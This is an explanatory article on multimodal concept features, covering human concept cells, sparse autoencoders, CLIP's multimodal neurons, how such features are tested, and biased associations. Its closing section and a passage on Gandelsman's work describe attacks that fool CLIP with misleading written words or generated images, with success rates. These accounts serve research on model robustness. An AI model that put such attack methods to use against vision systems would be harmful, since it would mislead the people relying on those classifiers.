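# Multimodal concept features: units in neural networks that respond to the same idea in text and in images

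## What a multimodal concept feature is and how one is recognised

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with captions, contains a unit that becomes active for a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Such a unit is a multimodal concept feature, a part of a neural network that responds to one person, place or idea in more than one modality or form of depiction. A modality is a form of input, here text or images. OpenAI took the discovery as a clue that artificial and natural vision may both work by abstraction.

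Words can reach a model in two ways. A typed prompt arrives as text tokens, which are words supplied as symbols. A photographed street sign contains pictured text, which is only a pattern of pixels until the network has learned to read it. Writers often call both "text", but much of what follows depends on the difference.

### Concept cells in the human brain

The comparison with the brain goes back to *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The study involved eight patients with epilepsy that drugs did not control. Doctors had placed electrodes deep in each patient's brain to find where the seizures began, and fine wires on the electrodes recorded the firing of nearby cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for long-term memory. In a first session, the patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people,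 landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, they saw three to eight different views of each subject whose picture had triggered a response.

The wires recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and 650 were small clusters of cells whose signals the team could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and each responsive unit reacted on average to only 2.8% of the pictures it was tested on. Fifty-one of the 132 were invariant, meaning that they responded to the same subject in quite different pictures. One unit fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters "Halle Berry", but not for images of Catwoman that did not show Berry. Another fired for the Sydney Opera House and also for the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Far fewer units responded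 to names than to varied pictures. The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and eight of the 132 responsive units reacted to a subject and its name but to no other name.

To decide whether a unit counted as invariant, the team lowered the response threshold step by step and tracked the hit rate (the share of the subject's pictures that passed the threshold) and the false positive rate (the share of all other pictures that passed it). They plotted one rate against the other and measured the area under the curve, which is 1 for a unit that separates the subject perfectly from everything else and about 0.5 for a unit that does not separate them. They repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures, and called the unit invariant only if the area for the real set was larger than the area for every random set. The median area for the 51 units was 0.94.

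Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that the brain has "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each stand for one thing, such as one's grandmother, and nothing else. First, eight of the 51 units responded to two different subjects. Second, a half-hour session covers only a tiny portion of the things a person can recognise, so a unit may also respond to things that were not shown. Third, if each cell stood for only one of the many thousands of things a person knows, a search with fewer than a hundred pictures should almost never find a picture that activates it. They found such pictures quickly, which suggests that each cell responds to several things. The dispute is still open, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* defends the view that such cells are grandmother cells after all.

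The 2005 experiment tested only vision, since patients read the written names on a screen. A follow-up in *Current Biology* in 2009 added names spoken by a computer. It had seven patients, according to Zimmer's *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues* (2009). One neuron fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey, her written name and her spoken name, and more weakly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Some cells responded to the face and name of the experimenter, whom the patients had met only a day or two earlier, according to Medical Xpress' *Oprah, Luke Skywalker and Maradona* (2009). So at least some of these responses form quickly.

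Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, used the same design with six patients and found 35 responsive units among 450. Firing mostly did not differ between pictures of the same person, but it differed more often between the pictures and the name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* starts from 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name. That share is higher than the eight of 132 in the 2005 study, but the two studies selected their units differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, call the Halle Berry cells "somewhat contentious" and note that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-authored the 2005 study, has since come to doubt them.

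### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, applies a simple function and outputs one number, its activation. (In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, Feucht and Bau explain, most papers use "neuron" for a filter that slides across the whole picture and produces a map of activations.) The activations of a layer with D neurons can be treated as a point in a D-dimensional space, with each neuron as one axis. A concept could equally well lie along a slanted line, called a feature direction. Its strength is then a weighted sum over many neurons' activations, and no single neuron is very informative. OpenAI's researchers found a likely example in CLIP, which can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco. They found no San Francisco neuron and supposed that the information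 is in a direction or some more complicated shape.

The superposition hypothesis is a reason to expect slanted directions. It proposes that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A space with D dimensions has room for only D directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts and look polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

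A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for finding such directions. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, and researchers also call it a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who built dictionaries for Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, give it this form:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

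Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, $b$ a fixed bias vector, $d_i$ the decoder direction of entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ the activation of that entry. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either off or on to some positive degree. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most entries to zero, and the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ stops the autoencoder from escaping the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions. Each entry of the list, with its direction and its activation on every input, is a dictionary feature. In Claude 3 Sonnet the lists ran to 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token.

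Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of the features in their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the dictionary does find features that a search through neurons would miss. But a dictionary feature is a learned approximation, and when it behaves oddly, the cause may lie in the model or in the autoencoder. The autoencoder's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to 35% that no feature accounts for.

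### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has two separate networks. The image encoder, either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The text encoder does the same for a caption. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) reports that the base version of the text encoder is a 12-layer transformer with 63 million parameters, and that CLIP was trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet.

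Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The procedure, which OpenAI's researchers set out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), computes the similarity of every image embedding to every caption embedding in the batch, an N × N table, and raises the N entries for true pairs while lowering the N² − N entries for false ones. Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of caption $j$, both scaled to length one, and let $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$. The loss is then

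$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ji}}}\right]$$

with $t$ a scale factor that the model also learns. The first logarithm measures how well image $i$ picks out its own caption among the N captions, and the second how well caption $i$ picks out its own image. Both encoders started from scratch, without weights from earlier training.

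*Generative Models* (2026) points out that the loss contains no object labels, so all the supervision comes from the pairing of images with captions. The loss also acts on the encoders only through their final embeddings, so it doesn't require a unit in the middle of the image encoder to have a counterpart in the text encoder. But captions tend to describe what a picture is about, and Feucht and Bau argue that CLIP has to extract high-level meaning from images to do well at all. They find it less surprising that such features exist than that some of them are single neurons.

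### Three claims that need separate evidence

A claim that a network "responds to the same idea in text and images" can mean at least three things.

"Multimodal" may mean that a vision model recognises pictured text. The Spider-Man neuron is in CLIP's image encoder, which receives the word "spider" as pixels, never as text tokens. The network has connected the look of some letters with the look of an animal and a costume. This is a real abstraction, and the Halle Berry cell's response to her written name is its human counterpart, but it takes place within one modality.

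Calling a representation multimodal may mean that an image encoder and a text encoder map their inputs into the same embedding space. CLIP is trained directly for this, and one can check it by measuring whether matching image-text pairs have more similar embeddings than mismatched pairs. This measurement covers only the encoders' outputs. Two encoders could agree closely on the final embedding and have nothing in common inside, just as two calculators with different circuits can show the same sum.

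It may also mean that one network processes image input and text tokens with the same internal feature. CLIP's neurons cannot provide evidence for this, because none of them receives both. Multimodal language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, are the natural place to look, because both kinds of input pass through the same layers. Templeton and colleagues report that features from dictionaries they trained only on text, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also fire on relevant images. A dictionary trained on the embeddings of both CLIP encoders is a borderline case, because one of its features can fire for both a photograph and a caption, but the two inputs have already gone through different networks.

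### Four tests

It is easy to show that a unit fires for some striking examples in two modalities, but this establishes little. Four further measurements can be used to judge how important the result is.

Selectivity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues, who call it specificity, had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activating examples per feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations matched the proposed concept well, and weak ones less so. For example, a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Selectivity also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a certain bridge, and a feature fires on all of those and on 1% of the rest. Then only about 9% of the images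 that activate the feature show the bridge, even though its strongest examples might all show it.

Sensitivity is the probability that a feature fires when its concept is present. A gallery of activating examples cannot measure this because it leaves out every case where the feature did not fire. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring it and settled for spot checks. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) introduced a systematic method in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They applied this to a dictionary with a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. Most features did well, but among 1,347 that scored high on interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer and 23 on a fifth or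 fewer. Human judges who did not know which texts had failed rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the real examples, against 83% for texts that did activate the feature, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. One known cause is absorption, where a general feature such as "math" does not fire on a text about algebra because a narrower algebra feature fires instead.

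All of that was measured on text. For a multimodal concept feature, sensitivity has to be measured separately for text and images, because a feature could fire on nearly every written mention of a person but only one in ten photographs of them, and a single average would hide the difference.

A feature has a causal effect if its activation changes what the model does. The usual test is steering, which means setting the activation by hand and watching the output. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for errors in code to three times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet produced an error message for a program without errors. When they set the feature to a strongly negative value on a program that did contain an error, the model gave the output the program would have had without the error. This is better evidence than activation alone, and the 2005 recordings in patients provide no such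 evidence because the team only recorded the cells' activity. But values that far outside the normal range may produce effects the feature never has in ordinary use. Steering on a text prompt also shows only that the feature matters for text. To show that the model relies on the feature when processing a photograph, one has to suppress the feature while the model describes the photograph and see whether the description changes.

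The last test is a control for features that fire on any image. Such a feature has perfect sensitivity for photographs of bridges, and if the experimenter shows it only bridges, its selectivity looks perfect too. The risk is greatest when a dictionary was trained on text alone, because images may produce activations unlike any in its training data, and a feature that works well on text can then fire on any picture. Similarly, within text, Templeton and colleagues found several features that fire strongly on the marker at the start of every sequence, and had to set them aside when ranking features by average activation. Experimenters can control for this by showing unrelated images of the same general sort and checking whether the feature responds more to the concept than to those images. The 99 random picture sets served this purpose in 2005.

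## Neurons in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and written names

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) presented the Spider-Man neuron as one of many similar units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied only CLIP's image encoder, so the text these neurons respond to is text shown in images. They set aside the agreement between CLIP's image and text encoders because the training objective produces it directly.

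### How the team examined the neurons

Most of their examples come from the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet, a standard type of convolutional network. The layer has about 2,560 neurons, and a single attention step after it pools their activation maps into the image embedding. The team found similar neurons in every size of CLIP they examined, but had trouble producing clear visualisations for the largest models.

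The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron this way. The weakness is that the top images may have several things in common. If they all show a man in a red costume on a film poster, the neuron could be responding to the man, the costume or the poster.

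Feature visualisation creates an image instead. An algorithm repeatedly changes the pixels of an input in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation, so what appears in the result is there because it excites the neuron. This works badly for a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture. The algorithm tends either to blend them into nonsense or to draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a version that looks for one kind of picture at a time, such as faces, logos, buildings or text. They collected images of that kind and trained a linear classifier on the network's lower layers to tell them apart from ordinary photographs. They then maximised

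$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

where $g$ turns the picture $x$ into lower-layer activations, $f$ turns those into the neuron's activation, and $w$ holds the classifier's weights. The product $g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))$ estimates how much each lower-layer activation contributes to the neuron, so the second term rewards face-like activations only to the extent that the neuron uses them. When the team left out the gradient and rewarded face-like activations directly, the images came out much worse. The method still has a bias, though, because an algorithm that is told to look for a face will tend to draw one. Its pictures are good evidence of which face a neuron prefers and weaker evidence that faces matter much to it.

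For text, the team rendered English dictionary words as images, ran them through the encoder and ranked them by how strongly they activated each neuron. This is the most useful method for testing whether a neuron responds across modalities, because the ranking would have no meaningful order if the neuron responded only to black letters on a white background.

### How many neurons have a clear meaning

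The team sampled 50 neurons from the layer and classified them by hand. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic, although each of the separate things they responded to was interpretable, and the team could make no sense of the remaining three (6%). The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement about what "interpretable" means. The team relied mainly on visualisations and on the images and words that activated each neuron most.

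"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" uses a mechanical rule to count region neurons, which respond to a part of the world. A neuron qualifies if its five most activating words are all on a list of geographic words (continents, countries, provinces, cities, and the related adjectives and currencies). In the CLIP model RN50x4, 64 neurons qualified, or 2.5% of the layer, and in other CLIP models the share was between 2% and 4%. The rule misses a Canada neuron that responds strongly to "hockey" and a German one that responds to "volkswagen", because those words aren't on the list. After adjusting for such misses, the paper estimates the share at about 4% on a conservative definition and perhaps 8% on a liberal one.

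A region neuron typically responds to the names of a region's countries and cities, its architecture, well-known people, clothing and wildlife, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many region neurons also respond to the region's location on an unlabelled world map. For example, a Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears, coniferous forests and the top third of the map. Other groups of neurons respond to emotions, religions, art styles, brands, holidays, fictional universes, periods of time, or the number of people or things in a picture.

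The region neurons also show why sensitivity has to be tested separately. The Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities, but the United States neuron mostly does not fire for American places that have a narrower neuron, such as one for the West Coast, as in absorption in sparse autoencoders. A United States neuron can therefore look excellent in a gallery and still miss many pictures of the United States.

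### The Spider-Man neuron and the Donald Trump neuron

The Spider-Man neuron is number 244 in RN50x4. It responds to spiders, the costumed hero and images of the word "spider", as well as to spider-themed icons and other heroes and villains from the films and comics. Goh and colleagues compare it with neuron 483 of Inception v1, an older image classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The comparison shows that neuron 244 responds to a much wider range of images, but it uses example pictures and so does not measure sensitivity. The likeness to the Halle Berry cell is equally informal. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compares CLIP with the brain more systematically, but it uses fMRI, which cannot resolve single cells.

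The evidence for the Donald Trump neuron is better. The team divided its range of activation into bands of equal width and drew the same number of images for each band from data like CLIP's training data, searching through millions of images to fill the most extreme bands. A person who could not see the activations then sorted about 650 images into categories. More than 90% of the images with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero related to Trump, including caricatures and effigies as well as photographs. The neuron also responded to his political symbols, such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

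This procedure measures selectivity at each level of activation, but Goh and colleagues state that it does not measure sensitivity. Most images in the data produce activations near zero, so if the neuron failed to respond to half of all photographs of Trump, those failures would be mixed in with so many unrelated pictures that they would hardly show up in the plot.

A second experiment comes closer to testing sensitivity. The team searched Google Images for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone, removed those in which the face was unclear, and recorded the neuron's response to each person. The neuron responded most strongly to Trump, by a wide margin, and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. But the photographs all show the same kind of scene, and the team had removed the hardest ones, so the neuron might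 do worse on ordinary pictures.

The neuron's lowest values came from pictures of musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team collected ten more for each topic from an image search, without looking at their activations first. These images generally gave values between three and six standard deviations below zero. The team measured these values before the ReLU step, which sets all negative values to zero, so the neuron passes the same output to the rest of the network for a picture of King as for any other image that scores below zero.

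The team labelled more than 400 images in the same way for a neuron that responds to East Africa. At high activations, the neuron responded to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it mostly responded to the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the images that activated it most strongly would have called it a neuron for East African countries and missed most of what it responds to.

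### Why the team calls them topic features

Topic features in a language model are active for text about a subject, whatever the exact words. Goh and colleagues consider their neurons the visual version of these features, partly because of the neurons' weaker responses to related things. A Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, and a neuron for morning fires for pictures of breakfast. A neuron that responds mainly to words about mental illness responds more weakly to drugs and sad faces, and its lowest values come from sport, exercise and music events. This pattern would be unexpected in a detector of a single object, but it fits a topic, which includes both central examples and related ones. The team avoids the term "grandmother neuron" for this reason, and thinks that even "concept neuron", a term from brain research, could lead people to read too much into these units.

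Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. Several neurons, often with related meanings, represent each of them jointly. For example, the Trump neuron helps represent Pence. OpenAI's researchers could not predict exactly who would get a neuron, but it seemed to depend partly on chance, on how often the person appears in the training data and on how strongly people react to them. They collected the data in 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton. San Francisco also has no neuron of its own, and OpenAI reports that it did not split neatly into neurons for "California" and "city".

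The team also found that the image encoder's activations for rendered words behave like word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language researchers use to represent word meanings. They rendered a word as an image, recorded the encoder's activations and subtracted the average over many other word images. The subtraction is needed because all the images show black letters on a white background, which makes their activations similar whatever the word. Without it, "terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (where 1 means the same direction), which is little evidence that the encoder links the two concepts.

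After the subtraction, words with related meanings often had similar activations. The nearest neighbours of "Jesus" included "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and those of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "PlayStation". The neighbours of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which have similar spellings but little to do with the country. In an older embedding trained on text, the neighbours of "France" included Austria, Belgium and Germany. The difference is probably because the layer also contains typographic neurons, which respond to spelling, such as one for words ending in "-ing". The well-known sum "king" minus "man" plus "woman" led to "queen" in some cases, but only after the team had removed the typographic neurons.

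Spelling may also explain some of the polysemantic neurons. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The team calls such neurons "conjoined" because their meanings seem to share one superficial feature, such as the letters "Phil", but otherwise differ. They suggest that such a neuron may have formed early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or that storing both meanings in one neuron saves space. They had not ruled out coincidence, since a neuron that responds to hundreds of different things will probably respond to two whose names share some letters.

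### Biased associations

The neurons also learned prejudices from the data. OpenAI lists a Middle East neuron (number 1895) associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron (395) that responds to Latin America, and a neuron (1257) that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Another neuron responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack", "Islam" and "Allah". The same association appears when all the neurons' responses to images of words are taken together. With the average subtracted, "Terrorist" was closer to "Muslims" (cosine similarity 0.52) than to any other word that did not contain "terror".

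Goh and colleagues point out that such a neuron need not lead to biased decisions. A "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech might help CLIP match a hateful picture with a caption that argues against it. But they also examined which neurons CLIP relies on to match sentences about feelings with images. CLIP used a neuron for LGBT symbols for "accepted", one for being overweight for "confident" and one for Asian culture for "pressured". This is better evidence of harm than the neurons alone, because it shows that CLIP uses the associations when it scores captions.

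The region neurons' implications for fairness are harder to judge. About 4% of RN50x4's region neurons concern Africa, which has around 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. But the model has separate neurons for three parts of Africa and could represent individual countries through combinations of neurons, so the 4% share doesn't fully measure what it can represent about the continent.

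### How matching captions could produce such neurons

Goh and colleagues think these neurons are a natural result of training on captions. Captioning a photograph from a stadium requires knowing which sport it is and perhaps who is playing. Text models learn topic features easily, and CLIP's training rewards the two encoders for producing similar embeddings, so either the text encoder gives up its topic features or the image encoder learns visual equivalents. The team calls the second outcome "inverse grounding". Researchers usually hope that images will help language models understand the physical world better, but here a vision model learned more abstract features from language.

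The last step of CLIP shows how this could work. The team approximates the score for an image and a caption as

$$\text{score} = \frac{x^{\top} W t}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

where $x$ lists the activations of the final layer's neurons, $t$ represents the caption and $W$ is a fixed matrix. The approximation leaves out where things are in the picture. For a given caption, $Wt$ assigns one weight to every neuron, and the top of the fraction adds up each activation times its weight. If one neuron is active for everything to do with Spider-Man, it can raise the score of every caption about Spider-Man at once, whether the picture shows the costume, a drawing or the word.

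The weights can also show how neurons combine. The team computed them for sentences about feelings, kept the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion and removed by hand those that respond to pairs of letters. "Jealous" combined a neuron for success with one for grumpiness, and "bored" combined relaxed with grumpy. To check that these results were not just a by-product of the approximation, they raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while the encoder processed a blank image, and the score for the matching word rose. This is a causal test, but it intervenes one step before the output and uses a blank image, so it does not show how much the neuron matters for a real photograph.

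Another experiment shows that single neurons carry a lot of useful information. The team trained a linear classifier for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and let it use only three neurons per category on average. The right category was among its five best guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but surprisingly good for so few neurons. One bird neuron helped identify kites, magpies and albatrosses.

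The explanation accounts for the topics better than for the single neurons. Rotating the activations and adjusting $W$ to match leaves the score unchanged, since $x^{\top}Wt = (Qx)^{\top}(QW)t$ for any rotation $Q$. After such a rotation, each topic would lie along a slanted direction and no neuron would have a clear meaning, yet CLIP would match captions just as well. So something else must favour individual neurons. ReLU is a plausible candidate because it acts on each neuron separately, so it would make sense for the network to align its topics with units that ReLU can switch off. The team's impression that single neurons were easier to interpret than random directions fits this idea.

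The training method may matter as well as the data. *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (2017) describes a network with a joint layer for faces and names, trained so that few units are active at a time. Its unit 326 responded to Halle Berry's face and to her name when each was presented alone, and a simple threshold on that unit identified her face with nearly 90% accuracy. In an ordinary autoencoder built for comparison, only 27 of the 512 joint-layer units responded to both faces and names. Unlike CLIP's neurons, these units receive both kinds of input, so this is not a direct precedent for neuron 244. But it does suggest that training for sparse activity helps single units to represent a person.

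The training data may also explain how the neurons respond to other languages, if the network learned to read only where the captions gave it enough examples. Goh and colleagues found a neuron for positive feelings that responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", even though they had filtered CLIP's training data to be English. They found no word in a non-Latin script that the network connected with its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing activated the neuron for the right region, but apparently as a visual sign of the place, much like a flag.

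### What later tests of CLIP's neurons found

Other researchers have also found abstract units in CLIP. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Ghiasi and colleagues found features in 2022 for ideas such as death and music, which responded to images that did not look alike. Most later tests address the harder questions of how well people understand a unit and whether it affects the model's output.

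Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how well people could understand individual units in nine image models, including a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. They drew 84 random units from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the new images had the most extreme activations, participants were right about 80% of the time. Feature visualisations helped them less than real images did.

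Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the models, one of them the CLIP ResNet-50, by taking the test images from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it fell almost to chance. The drop has no obvious explanation in a second, unrelated meaning at lower activations, since activations fell off smoothly without separate peaks. It confirms on a random sample of units what the East Africa neuron showed, that people who have seen a unit's strongest images know much less about the unit than they think. It is also a reason to treat the 76% from 2021 with caution, because that judgement rested mainly on strongest examples. However, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones in both CLIP models in the study, which supports the 2021 work because Goh and colleagues had looked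 at the last layer.

These tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs, so they don't show whether the units respond to drawings or written names. But they do show that a neuron's label should be based on its whole range of activation.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, tested whether neurons matter by removing them from ViT-B/32. Unlike RN50x4, this CLIP model has a vision transformer as its image encoder, and its neurons are further from the output. The researchers found that removing one neuron reveals little, because many neurons store the same information and others make up for the loss. They therefore isolated the part of each neuron's effect that passes through later attention heads straight to the output, so that the rest of the network could not compensate. When they replaced the activations of every neuron in layer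 9 with their average, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced only the isolated effects, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

Gandelsman and colleagues found that each neuron's isolated effect mattered for fewer than 2% of the images. When they replaced the effect with its average for the other images, accuracy hardly changed. If the same holds in RN50x4, a neuron's weak responses to loosely related things, like the Trump neuron's response to Pence, may have little influence on what CLIP does. But ImageNet tests object categories, and weak associations could matter more for captions about politics or emotions.

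The neurons were also polysemantic more often than the 2021 count would suggest. One of them pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to fool CLIP. They looked for concepts that shared neurons with the wrong answer, had a language model describe scenes containing those concepts, and generated pictures from the descriptions. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures of dogs made this way led CLIP to choose "deer", against 0.3 when they started from random neurons. In four other tests, the average was between five and eight out of 100. The attack's success matters more than the exact rates, because the attack depends on the neurons having several meanings.

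Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used the same model but raised the activation of single units instead of removing them. They set one unit to a very high value across the whole image and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. A few neurons steered the output as strongly as the best dictionary features. In layer 11, a sample of a quarter of the neurons reached only about 50 words, while a quarter of the dictionary features reached about 550. Much of this gap arises because the dictionary has many more entries than the layer has neurons. The result still fits the 2021 account, in which a few concepts have their own neuron and most do not.

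*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports much poorer results for neurons. It scores each unit by the average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by how strongly they do so. A unit that responds to close-ups of koalas scores about 0.9. In a large CLIP vision transformer, the best original unit in any of the tested layers scored 0.01, while the best dictionary features scored up to 1.00. People's judgments of which of two image sets was more focused matched the scores in 79% of cases.

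The study does not show that neuron 244 is meaningless, for two reasons. First, its "neurons" are coordinates of the running total that a transformer's layers add to, or of the final embedding. No activation function acts on each coordinate separately, so there is less reason to expect a single one to represent a concept. Second, the similarity measure comes from an image encoder that compares how pictures look. A photograph of a spider, a man in a costume and the printed word "spider" would probably get a low similarity, so the measure would give low scores to the kind of abstraction that makes neuron 244 interesting.

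Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, generated 495,000 images of colour names in which the word named one colour and the font and background had two others, such as "red" in green letters on blue. They sorted the neurons of CLIP's image encoder by what activated them. Some responded to a colour, some to any word, some to one particular colour word, and a smaller group to one colour whether it appeared as the word, the font or the background. This last group appeared in fairly shallow layers, whereas earlier work had found multimodal neurons only in deep ones. Neurons that respond to words were most common in the deepest layers. Arias and colleagues think the multimodal colour neurons appear early because colour is a simple property, which a network can represent in its early layers. If so, the depth of a multimodal neuron may depend on how abstract its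 concept is.

A neuron that responds to any written word also responds to the written name of a concept, so it can be mistaken for a multimodal feature. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) separates such units from those that respond to content. Some units in CLIP's vision transformers are active for pictures of one kind of thing, such as mallards or film cameras. Others are active for pictures that have only text in common, and maps of the image regions that drive these units highlight the letters. The 2021 ranking of dictionary words partly controlled for this, because "spider" would not rank near the top for a neuron that responds to letters in general. The units that respond to any text still affect CLIP's output, and its classifications can depend on them when a picture contains a misleading word.

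## Typographic attacks: when a written word overrides the picture

If one neuron responds both to a thing and to its written name, writing the name in a picture can activate the neuron. Goh and colleagues saw that this makes CLIP easy to fool. They used the term "typographic attack" for adding a misleading word to a picture so that the model classifies the picture by the word. Earlier attacks on image models usually required software to compute a pattern of pixels, but OpenAI pointed out that this one needs only pen and paper.

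### From the finance neuron to the piggy bank

Neuron 1330 of the CLIP model RN50x4, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When OpenAI researchers put that string on a photograph of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank.

A linear classifier that sits on top of CLIP gives each category $k$ a score $z_k=\sum_j w_{kj}x_j$, where $x_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_{kj}$ its weight for that category. The probability of a category is proportional to $e^{z_k}$. Piggy banks activate neuron 1330, so the classifier has reason to give that neuron a positive weight for "piggy bank". A dog normally leaves it inactive, but "$$$" switches it on. If its activation rises by $\Delta$ and nothing else changes, the odds of "piggy bank" against "dog" grow by the factor

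$$e^{(w_{\text{bank}}-w_{\text{dog}})\,\Delta}$$

An exponent of 5, for example, multiplies the odds by about 150. The top label can therefore change from "dog" to something else even if the neurons that respond to dogs are as active as before.

The string changes other activations too, so the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of neuron 1330. Isolating it would require holding the neuron at its usual level while the string is in the picture, and checking whether the classification returns to "dog". But the team did choose attacks by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. They picked "$$$", "trash" and "meow" this way, and all three could change the classification. That is good evidence that CLIP's response to written words affects its decisions about objects.

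### Success rates in 2021

In the first attacks, Goh and colleagues stuck wrong labels on common objects, for example putting a sheet of paper with the name of an electronic gadget on an apple. The labels often changed the classification. To measure how often, they automated the attack. They placed the attack text at the same eight positions and in the same style on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and counted a success if the target category became the model's first choice. They did not count photographs that the model had already put in that category. Without any text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the photographs.

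When the word "trash" was added to the photographs, the linear classifier labeled 95.4% of them as waste containers. "Shark" led it to label 62.2% as great white sharks, "meow" 46.5% as Siamese cats, and "$$$" 36.4% as piggy banks. The text changed between 7% and 8.5% of the pixels. The "$$$" attack, which targets the finance neuron, is a vivid example but not a strong one, since it failed on nearly two-thirds of the photographs. The best attack the team found succeeded 97% of the time. Some of the other attack words, including "iPod" and "pizza", came from a search through short category names, so their success isn't evidence about any particular neuron.

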